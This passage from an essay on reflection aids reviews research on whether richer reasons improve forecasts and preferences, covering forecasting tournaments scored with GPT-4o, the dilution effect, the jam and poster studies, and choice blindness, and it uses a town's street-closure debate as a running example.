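Real results will be less clear, because people forget things they once understood, and a reason about shops may be useful on more than one issue. The AI group's advantage could disappear after two weeks even if its members had thought carefully about the street, formed a view and then forgotten most of the details.

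A higher score on the new issue would be the best sign of a lasting habit, but only if the answers are coded strictly. A resident who had learned to write like answer H could reuse the same phrases about library fines, and a careless coder would again give them full credit. The researchers should check whether the answer gives reasons specific to the library, such as that poor families stop borrowing or that readers wait months for a novel.

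## Do higher scores go with more accurate judgements?

Someone who scores higher on a new issue two weeks after using an aid may have a real habit of looking at both sides and still be no better at getting things right. To test whether their judgements are more accurate, researchers need questions whose answers eventually become known. For example, if the town closes its main street to cars, anyone with the shops' accounts can check a year later whether trade fell by a tenth, whereas nobody can look up whether the town should close the street.

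Forecasting tournaments use only questions whose answers will later be known. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between late June and the end of September. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Forecasters give a probability and their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, so researchers can compare the reasoning with what happened, and hindsight can't have influenced what the forecasters wrote.

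### Measuring accuracy

In the largest such comparison, published in 2026, Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o look for sixty patterns of reasoning in forecasters' explanations. The explanations came from a tournament on world politics and economics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The researchers kept only each person's first explanation for each yes-or-no question. They also dropped explanations under ten words, because many people had picked stock phrases from a menu. This left 55,463 forecasts on 368 questions.

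They measured accuracy in two ways, both based on the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$BS = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Some questions are much easier than others, so for single forecasts the researchers subtracted each person's Brier score from that of the "local crowd", the median of the previous eleven people's forecasts. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 60% and a forecaster's is 70%. If the event happens, the crowd scores 0.16 and the forecaster scores 0.09, which is 0.07 better. If it doesn't, the crowd scores 0.36 and the forecaster scores 0.49, which is 0.13 worse.

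The other measure covers a person's whole season. For each question, the researchers averaged the person's Brier scores over all the days the question was open and calculated how many standard deviations better or worse this was than other people's average. They then averaged the results across questions. They included a person's season only if it had explanations for at least ten questions, which gave 1,770 season records.

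### What the reasons predicted

The researchers combined the pattern scores into one by a regression method called LASSO, which gives each pattern a weight and sets the weight to zero if the pattern adds too little to the prediction. They always tested the weights on data they had not used to set them. For comparison, they did the same with 122 older text measures, which included AutoIC's complexity scores and counts of various types of word. These are the correlations with accuracy:

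| Measure | Single forecast | Forecaster over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty patterns, combined | .19 | .51 |
| Older text measures, combined | .06 | .39 |
| Length (square root of word count) | below .01 | .24 |

A correlation of .51 is high for a measure based on only a few short explanations per person, but the measure accounts for only about 26% of the variation in accuracy. For single forecasts, it accounts for less than 4%.

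The difference between the two columns is mostly due to luck. A forecaster who says 10%, and is exactly right about the chances, will still look foolish one time in ten. Over many questions the bad luck and good luck roughly cancel out. Suppose skill accounts for a share $s$ of the variation in accuracy on single forecasts, luck accounts for the rest, and luck on one question has nothing to do with luck on the next. If some measure of reasoning correlates with skill at $\rho$, its correlation with average accuracy over $n$ forecasts is

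$$r_n = \rho\sqrt{\frac{ns}{1+(n-1)s}}$$

With $\rho = .6$ and $s = .04$, the correlation is .12 for one forecast and .42 for the average of 24, even though the link between reasoning and skill is the same in both cases. In the real data, averaging also reduces errors in scoring the explanations. The two accuracy measures also differ in that only the season measure rewards people for updating their forecasts later.

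Most studies of reflection aids collect one short answer from each person, so the lower figure, .19, is the better guide to how much researchers could learn from such an answer about the accuracy of the accompanying judgement.

A low-scoring explanation is a reasonable warning of poor accuracy, but a high-scoring one is hardly a better sign of accuracy than a middling one. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the season records into nine equal groups by their combined score, average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.12 across the middle three groups and 0.08 across the top three. For single forecasts, nearly all the improvement was in the bottom third.

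Hindsight could have inflated these results. GPT-4o was trained on text written after the tournament, so it might have marked down reasoning that was already known to have led to the wrong answer. The researchers checked this by applying the same weights to a different study, whose questions were settled in the summer of 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were nearly as high, at .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, so hindsight can't explain much of the original result.

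The other problem is that GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the explanation. The pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the two matched, for example whether someone who wrote that an event was very unlikely also gave it a low probability. This is sensible to check, but it isn't a property of the text alone. GPT-4o's access to the forecasts also makes a comparison with human raters less fair. Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness without seeing the forecasts, and they gave a lot of weight to length. Their ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at only .07, compared with .23 for the combined score. In the newer study, human ratings did slightly better than the combined score on single forecasts (.19) and worse on forecasters (.33).

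A track record is better evidence than either. Among 990 forecasters with results from two successive seasons, accuracy in the later season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the earlier one and at .55 with the combined score. Counting how often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy almost as well (.52) as analysing their reasons.

### Does complexity predict accuracy?

The combined score mixes many kinds of reasoning, most of which have little to do with complexity. In the 2022 paper, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues predicted more specifically that dialectical complexity would go with accuracy and elaborative complexity would not. Forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident, and earlier research had found that people who wrote with more dialectical complexity held less confident and less extreme views, while elaborative complexity went with the opposite. They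 summarized their prediction as good forecasters writing more "howevers" but not more "moreovers". Using AutoIC on several tournaments, they found that the top forecasters did score higher on dialectical complexity.

The 2026 study gives this idea much less support. Its appendices list the weights that LASSO gave to each measure of complexity:

| Measure | Scored by | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
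|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity | AutoIC | 0 | 0 |
| Dialectical complexity | AutoIC | 0 | 0.004 |
| Elaborative complexity | AutoIC | 0 | 0 |
| Dialectical reasoning | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| Elaborative reasoning | GPT-4o | −0.001 | 0 |

The one positive weight is for dialectical complexity, the type the researchers had expected to matter, but it is tiny. If two forecasters are alike on every other older measure and one is a standard deviation higher in dialectical complexity, that person's predicted accuracy is 0.004 higher. The weight for using comparison classes, as the forecaster who mentioned the 2017 launch did, is twelve times as large.

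A measure can have a weight of zero and still be related to accuracy, because LASSO may keep only one of two overlapping measures. For example, people who compare a case with past cases may also write "however" more often, and then dialectical complexity would add little once comparison classes were in the model. The simple correlations for the three AutoIC scores can't be large, though, because none of the older measures, which include these scores, correlated at more than .28 with a forecaster's accuracy or more than .03 with the accuracy of a single forecast.

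Both ways of scoring complexity were also crude. Half the explanations had 35 words or fewer, which gives AutoIC very little text to score. Karvetski and colleagues describe GPT-4o's two patterns as preliminary indicators, not a substitute for the seven-point scale. Trained coders might find a stronger relationship.

Forecasters may do badly when they see only one side of a question, but gain little from the more elaborate reasoning that would earn a 5 for integrative complexity. Among the sixty patterns, "simplification bias", which means reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view, had the largest negative weight for forecasters (−0.036). It is close to what coders would give a 1. A larger effect at the low end of the scale would also fit the finding that scores distinguish weak forecasters better than strong ones, although nobody has tested this with the full scale.

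### People who reason well and people who are told to

All these correlations compare different people, or different explanations, as they already were. A reflection aid is meant to change what one person does, and correlations across people are a poor guide to the effect of such a change.

For example, forecasters who wrote more tended to be more accurate (.24), but longer explanations did not go with more accurate forecasts (below .01). Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It weakens every correlation at the level of single forecasts, but if it had weakened this one about as much as the combined score's, the correlation would have been around .09. A more likely explanation is that diligent people both write more and follow the news more closely, and requiring longer explanations would not make forecasters more diligent.

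The same could be true of complexity. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years of the same tournament. The more accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. People also did better if they had training in probability or worked in teams that shared information. Any of these could improve people's forecasts and, separately, the way they explain them. For example, one of the larger positive weights in the 2026 study was for expressing agreement with a teammate. Only people in teams can do this, so the weight may reflect the benefit of working in a team.

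If people settle on a forecast of 70% before writing their reasons, a prompt that makes those reasons more complex won't change the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that some of the explanations may be justifications after the fact.

Their last appendix comes closer to testing cause and effect. The tournament's organisers had randomly assigned some new forecasters to a training module on probability, which covered comparison classes, combining estimates and avoiding overconfidence. The 214 trained forecasters wrote longer explanations than the 199 untrained ones (42.5 words on average, compared with 29.0), with more statistical reasoning and more facts. Without an adjustment for length, the trained group also scored significantly higher on both dialectical and elaborative reasoning. But their forecasts were no more accurate, averaging −0.12 on the season measure, compared with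 −0.13 for the untrained group.

So an intervention can raise scores for reasoning, including scores for complexity, with no visible gain in accuracy. The better reasoning may still have helped, because the comparison could easily have missed a small gain. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the training had raised the combined score by 0.3 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of .51 were causal, accuracy would have improved by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Earlier analyses of the tournament did find that training made people more accurate, but that benefit could have come from what people learned about base rates, and the extra complexity in their writing could be a by-product.

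For a direct test, researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to write down the best reasons against their first impression before giving a probability, and others to write the same number of words without that instruction. They could then compare the two groups' Brier scores.

### When taking more into account makes people less accurate

In some experiments, conditions that made people think more complexly also made them more accurate. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes a 1987 study in which people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions thought more complexly, made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence in them. The increase in complexity statistically accounted for both improvements.

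Tetlock and Boettger suspected that whether higher scores go with more accurate judgements depends on the information people have. Considering more information should help if all of it is relevant, but if most of it is irrelevant, people who try to consider everything will give weight to information they should ignore.

The researchers asked students to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a preliminary test, at least 80% of students had judged each of these extra facts useless for predicting grades. Participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before making a prediction, and some expected to have to justify it. The researchers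 told everyone they could ignore the information and predict an average grade.

Irrelevant facts tend to make people's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. For example, a student who studies three hours a week seems less likely to get poor grades when people also learn that he is cheerful and plays tennis. Tetlock and Boettger found that this effect was stronger among people who expected to justify themselves. In a later paper, Tetlock and colleagues add that the people who thought in more complex ways were especially prone to it.

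Some participants got extra relevant facts that supported the same prediction, for instance that the Robert who studied 3 hours a week also found his courses boring. Accountable people responded more strongly to these facts as well. The experiment included this condition to rule out the possibility that they were just playing safe, since a general preference for the middle of the scale would not produce a stronger response. Accountable people used more of the information they had but were no better at judging which of it was useful.

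The result may not apply to everyone. According to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), earlier studies found that auditors also dilute their judgements, but that accountability doesn't make the effect larger. This may be because auditors are used to justifying their conclusions. Accountability can also make people defensive and more committed to a course in which they have already sunk money, according to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011).

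A reflection aid could raise people's scores while making their forecasts worse. For example, a chatbot might tell a resident that trade fell by a fifth when a similar town closed its main street, then add that the other town has a brass band and a twelfth-century church. The resident then writes that trade might fall, but that a town's character also matters to visitors. That answer would probably get a 3 for integrative complexity, but its forecast could be worse than if the chatbot had mentioned only the fall in trade.

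### Is complexity a virtue?

Many psychologists have treated complex thinking as simply better. Several well-known theories of how people mature, including Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, put it at the top of the scale, and the personality psychologist Dan McAdams wrote in 1990 that "complexity is superior to simplicity". Tetlock and colleagues disagreed in their 1993 paper on managers. They thought that one could draw both a flattering and an unflattering portrait of either type of thinker:

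| | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| Simple thinkers | Practical, decisive, principled, loyal | Rigid, overconfident, contemptuous of other views |
| Complex thinkers | Open-minded, balanced, willing to change their minds | Indecisive, impractical, easily misled |

To see which portraits were accurate, the researchers used data on 131 business students at Berkeley. Coders scored the integrative complexity of short stories that the students wrote about six pictures, such as one of a couple on a park bench. The students also described themselves in questionnaires, and 94 of them spent a weekend under observation in interviews, group discussions, games and social events. The observers did not know the complexity scores.

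The complex students described themselves as creative, independent and empathic, but the personality experts who spent the weekend with them rated them as more hostile (a correlation of .24), more inclined to exploit others (.27), less considerate (−.29) and less dependable (−.29). The complex students also fitted a standard profile of narcissism better (.27). A separate group of observers, who assessed them only as managers, rated them higher for initiative (.22) and for objectivity about themselves (.21).

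These correlations are small, and with so many ratings some would be significant by chance. But on the main personality instrument 18 of the 100 items were significant, when chance alone would produce about five. Intelligence doesn't seem to explain them, because complexity was almost unrelated to scores on the business school admission test. The observers' expectations may have played a part, since they saw more complex women as less warm (−.43) but hardly did so with men (−.05). Part of what annoyed the observers may have been complex students' greater reluctance to go along with a weekend of constant scrutiny, which other people might count in their favour.

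In this group, people who recognised other points of view in their writing tended, if anything, to treat others less well. This does not bear directly on accuracy, but it undermines the natural assumption that such people treat others better.

The American slavery debate is a harder case for the view that complex thinkers judge better, because there they were wrong about something that mattered enormously. Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) identified the complex thinkers as the compromisers, the Free-Soil Republicans and Buchanan Democrats. The abolitionists thought slavery was an evil no compromise could excuse, so they had little to trade off.

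Simple reasoning doesn't indicate moral clarity either, since slavery's most extreme defenders also reasoned simply. Tetlock and colleagues admit that even listing political moderation as a flattering trait was a value judgement that one could easily reverse.

### Facts and weights

The moderates were not necessarily wrong about the facts. Someone in 1855 could have correctly predicted that a campaign to end slavery would lead to war, and earned full marks in a forecasting tournament, but still drawn the wrong conclusion by giving too little weight to the freedom of millions of people.

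A preference about the main street also depends on both forecasts and the weight given to each outcome. Suppose two residents correctly expect that closing the street would prevent two injuries and cost the shops £100,000 in trade each year. One thinks preventing an injury is worth £80,000 of lost trade, so she values the benefit at £160,000 and wants the street closed. The other thinks it is worth £30,000, so he values the benefit at £60,000 and wants the street kept open. Their forecasts are equally accurate, so a test of accuracy would give them the same score.

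Accuracy can still improve a preference by the person's own standards. If the first resident had expected the shops to lose £200,000, they would have opposed the closure, and a better forecast would have brought their opinion into line with what they care about. If a reflection aid made people's forecasts more accurate, that would be a good reason to use it. But it would support only the factual part of the claim that people end up with better preferences, because the weights can't be checked against correct answers.

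Even the factual part requires a doubtful extrapolation from the present evidence. The forecasters were volunteers who answered questions about world events and knew someone would check their answers. Residents usually get no such feedback, and many of their forecasts are about what would happen if the town chose differently. For example, if the street stays open, nobody will learn how much trade the shops would have lost if it had closed.

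## Do more or richer reasons make a preference better?

Accurate forecasts are only part of what makes a preference better, because people who expect the same outcomes can still weigh them differently. Whether more reasons improve that weighing depends on what "better" means.

### Three meanings of "better"

A preference can be better informed, meaning it rests on true beliefs about the relevant facts. It can better match what the person cares about, as when someone who puts children's safety first prefers the safer street. Or it can be one the person would still endorse after further thought.

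A preference can have some of these qualities without the others. One resident may know all the traffic figures but oppose the closure to please a friend who owns a shop, although she thinks safety matters more. A false rumour may lead another resident to pick the option that suits him, and he may endorse that choice for years because nobody corrects him.

A longer list of reasons doesn't guarantee a better informed preference, since the reasons may be false, and a preference can be better informed without one. If closing the street would send lorries over a bridge that can't carry them, a resident who knows only that is better informed than one who has six reasons but doesn't know about the bridge. A longer list is still some evidence of being better informed, because someone who mentions disabled access has at least noticed it.

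Having more or richer reasons is more weakly linked to whether a preference reflects what a person cares about. People often choose music or friends that suit them without being able to say why, and they can also list reasons that mean little to them. People who have already heard the main objections to their preference should be more likely to endorse it later, because fewer unpleasant surprises await them. But a stubborn person will also endorse an old view. Of the three criteria, later endorsement is the easiest to test, because researchers can wait and ask again.

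### When giving reasons changes the choice

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams correlated with those of trained experts at .11, compared with .55 for the other students.

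In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed why they felt as they did about the courses, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think this happened because analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

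Expert opinion is a questionable standard for a preference. A student who likes a different jam from the experts has made no mistake by eating it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier work in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and tested whether people were happy with their own choices.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one to take home. An average of 25 days later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. The researcher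 also asked how much they liked it and how much they would sell it for. In the table, satisfaction is a standardised score, with 0 as the average.

| | Answered other questions (21 women) | Analysed reasons (22 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Average rating of the chosen poster on the day (1–9) | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Satisfaction when phoned | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The women who analysed their reasons were at least as pleased with their posters on the day as the women who did not, but less pleased a few weeks later. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking these posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. Once the posters were at home, the women presumably stopped analysing them and their usual taste returned.

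If regret came from choosing a humorous poster, women who analysed their reasons but still chose an art poster should have been as satisfied as women in the control group who chose one. They were less satisfied, scoring −0.10 compared with 0.23. The groups are too small for this difference to count strongly against the explanation, and some women may have switched from one art poster to the other.

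### Too much thinking, or too little?

Wilson and Schooler concluded from the jam study that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making", which is more cautious than the common reading that too much thinking is bad. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which defends deliberate thinking, points out two weaknesses in the study. Students may have matched their ratings to their written reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been relying on blurred memories. Five students who wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed more with the experts, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

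The poster study is less open to the first objection. The experimenter told the women they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons and threw the sheets into a bin in front of them. The women also chose their posters while alone in the room.

Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, repeated the course study with some changes and explained the harm differently. Students who reflected on how they were deciding processed less of the information than the control group, and were generally worse at telling important information from unimportant. They also said they had not weighted the information as they should have. On this account, the instruction to introspect interfered with thinking about the courses. In a reflection aid, then, a question about the street ("Who would lose if it closed?") may help where a question about oneself ("Why do you feel that way?") does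 not.

There is also no good evidence that people choose better when they don't think at all. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 people that tested whether distraction leads to better choices than deliberation. About 60% chose the best option, regardless of how they decided. In other studies, people rated how important each feature was to them, and most chose the option that fitted their ratings, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or decided at once.

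Prior knowledge seems to protect people from the effect of giving reasons. Among women who had taken few art courses, later satisfaction was 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the group that analysed reasons. Among those who had taken more, the figures were 0.14 and −0.02. The difference between these effects was not significant by itself, but Wilson and colleagues had found a similar pattern with political attitudes.

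The more knowledgeable women also gave more one-sided reasons. On average, 80% of their reasons about the art posters pointed the same way, compared with 65% for the others. The comparison included 18 women, and the difference narrowly missed significance. If the difference is real, a measure of two-sidedness would have given higher scores to the less knowledgeable women, whom the exercise misled most. People may give mixed reasons because they have considered both sides or because they don't know what they think.

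### Reasons for choices people never made

In the poster study, people probably gave reasons that had little to do with their first reaction, but the researchers couldn't check this for any individual. Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem by secretly replacing what a person chose with something they rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

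People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% if we include cases where they only later said they had noticed something. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as the rest. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair, so that feature can't have been the reason for their original choice.

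People can also be led to argue against their own moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with twelve statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should. Participants failed to correct about half the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters read the participants' explanations without knowing their original answers. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of the view they had first stated.

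A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how someone came to a view. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that used the same method, suggests that people look at their recorded answers and infer what their reasons must have been. A coder who reads only the explanation cannot tell whether it is such an inference or a report of the person's actual reasons.

These experiments don't show that people invent all their reasons. After some swaps, people gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as her smile, when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment but had an expert help people describe some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. In the moral survey, people were also more likely to notice a reversal when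 they felt strongly, but they missed almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers.

Deeper commitments may be harder to change. In a Swedish election study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), people detected no more than 22% of altered political answers, and some changed how they intended to vote. In a similar study before an Argentine presidential election, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), people missed 55% of the altered answers online, but their voting intentions did not change significantly. They were also less confident in altered answers, even those they didn't correct. The researchers interpret this as unconscious detection, but a simpler explanation is possible, because the program always moved altered answers close to the middle of the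 scale, and people tend to be less confident in moderate opinions.

A reason can also be a poor explanation of how someone formed a view but a good ground for holding it. A resident may oppose the closure because he dislikes the mayor, then mention disabled access when asked why. Access is still a good reason to oppose the closure, because disabled people need to reach the shops. Argument repertoire measures whether people know such reasons, and choice blindness doesn't undermine it for that purpose. People who argued fluently for a reversed opinion showed that they knew the other side's case. Hall and colleagues suggest that the reversals may reveal an openness to change that would otherwise be hard to see.

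### Can giving reasons create a preference?

If people can argue for an opinion they never held, they may also talk themselves into it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 140 people and then with another 232. Participants rated political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Everyone read some of their answers aloud, and half also explained them. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and a week later.

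People accepted about half the altered answers. When they rated those accepted statements again a week later, 41% of the ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side from their original view. For statements whose answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they held less confidently. Across all the altered answers, including those people corrected, the average shift after a week was about 5 to 7 points on a 100-point scale.

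Among accepted answers, the immediate shift was about 10 points larger when people had explained the false answer than when they had only read it aloud. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that arguing for a position strengthens the shift. That is plausible, but people who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of them, so the answers they still accepted may have been on the issues they cared about least. Across all altered answers, accepted or corrected, explaining made no significant difference to the shift. The time people spent talking about an accepted answer was also unrelated to how far they shifted.

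A person can have reasons for a view and sincerely endorse it a week later, yet hold it only because a tablet moved their mark. This makes later endorsement a questionable test of a better preference unless researchers also know how the person came to hold the view.

### The case for knowing the other side

The best argument for the measures is that people predictably leave out opposing reasons, even though Perkins's interviews showed that they can think of many when pressed. Someone who knows the opposing reasons has a chance to notice what they had neglected, and their view depends less on what came to mind first.

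In 1772, Benjamin Franklin recommended a similar method to the scientist Joseph Priestley, who was deciding whether to accept a job. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into columns for and against, and added reasons over three or four days as they occurred to him. The delay is sensible because a list made in one sitting depends on that day's mood and news. The women in the poster study listed their reasons in a single session.

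But adding reasons doesn't bring a preference steadily closer to what the person cares about. Suppose a resident's concerns have the following weights, with positive numbers in favour of closing the street.

| Consideration | Weight |
|---|---|
| Danger from cars | +4 |
| Noise | +1 |
| Lost trade | −3 |
| Access for disabled people | −3 |
| How the street would feel | +2 |

If she thinks only of danger and noise, the total is +5 and she wants the street closed. When she adds lost trade and access, the total falls to −1 and she wants it kept open. If those are all her concerns, she has corrected her answer by adding reasons. But if she also cares how the street would feel, which she finds hard to put into words, the full total is +1. In that case her first answer was right for her, and she dropped it because of a better but still incomplete list.

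Which error is more likely depends on the subject. Much of what people like about a jam or a painting is hard to put into words, whereas the main effects of a traffic policy, such as injuries and lost income, are easy to name. The jam and poster studies are therefore weaker evidence against giving reasons on public questions. The course study is more troubling, because the features of a course are fairly easy to describe, and students who considered all of them still agreed less with the experts. Considering every reason can also make a judgment worse if people give minor points too much weight, as they did when they predicted a student's grades from irrelevant facts.

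There is also less reason to trust a first reaction to a public question than a first reaction to a poster. Wilson and colleagues assume that people's untutored taste in posters usually serves them well, but say that analysing reasons could be useful when the first reaction is a prejudice. If a resident opposes the closure because he dislikes the teenagers who would gather there, changing his mind after listing reasons may well be an improvement.

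### An expert who can't explain

Suppose a woman who has run the street market for thirty years says only, "Don't close it. The place would die." She gets at most one point for argument repertoire and a 1 for integrative complexity. Yet she may have watched several similar schemes fail and be better informed than the resident who wrote answer C. If so, a good preference doesn't require richer stated reasons, and the town would be wrong to rank its residents' opinions by their scores.

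But a confident person who knows nothing about markets could say the same words. The town needs another way to tell that person from someone who does know, such as a record of past predictions, which was also the better guide in forecasting tournaments.

Asking her for reasons probably wouldn't harm her judgement much, if the results for women who knew about art apply to her. Patient questions about what she saw when other streets closed might also help everyone else by bringing out facts the council can check, much as expert guidance helped people describe their choice of face.

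### A fluent rationaliser

Another resident wants to keep the parking space outside his house. He writes an intricate answer about trade, deliveries and the elderly, and scores 5 for integrative complexity. He would have argued just as well for the closure if it had promised him a quieter garden, so richer reasons are not enough to make a preference better. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can do a milder form of this rationalising without realising it.

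Asking for the other side's reasons catches a rationaliser who knows only his own case, but a clever one will have learned those reasons in order to rebut them. A better test is whether his preference depends on the reasons he gives. Researchers could ask how strongly he would oppose the closure if trade were certain to rise. If trade was one of his main concerns, his opposition should weaken. If he immediately finds a new reason and is as firmly opposed as before, his preference probably didn't depend on the reasons he gave. One such answer wouldn't prove this, since people can have several good reasons for the same view.

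His arguments may still help other people make a better public decision, even if they don't make his own preference any better. If he is right that the elderly would struggle to reach the chemist, the council should plan for that, whatever he thinks about parking.

### Richer reasons, same preference

The last resident rates her support for closing the street at 6 out of 7 and gives two reasons, both in favour. After using a reflection aid, she adds two good reasons against and explains how they bear on the plan, but her rating is still 6. This may be common. In the trial by Li and colleagues, people who had used the chatbot changed their opinions by about as much overall as people who hadn't. When Strandberg and colleagues asked people to explain answers that the tablet had not altered, the answers hardly changed.

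Her rating alone can't show how she weighed the objections. She may have taken them seriously and found that safety still mattered more to her, or she may have listed them and given them no weight. She may also have become more worried about both the shops and the children, so that the two changes cancelled out.

If she did weigh the objections, her preference is better informed than before, even though she still favors the same side. It should also be more stable when someone repeats an objection she has already considered, but she should be willing to change it when someone raises a serious new one. A stubborn person would resist both. Researchers could test this two weeks later by giving each person one familiar objection and one new one of similar strength, and comparing how much each changes their preference.

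The reasons may also have changed what she wants in ways her rating doesn't show. She may now support the closure only if the council builds a drop-off bay near the shops. Disabled residents would probably care more about that condition than about a drop in her rating from 6 to 5.
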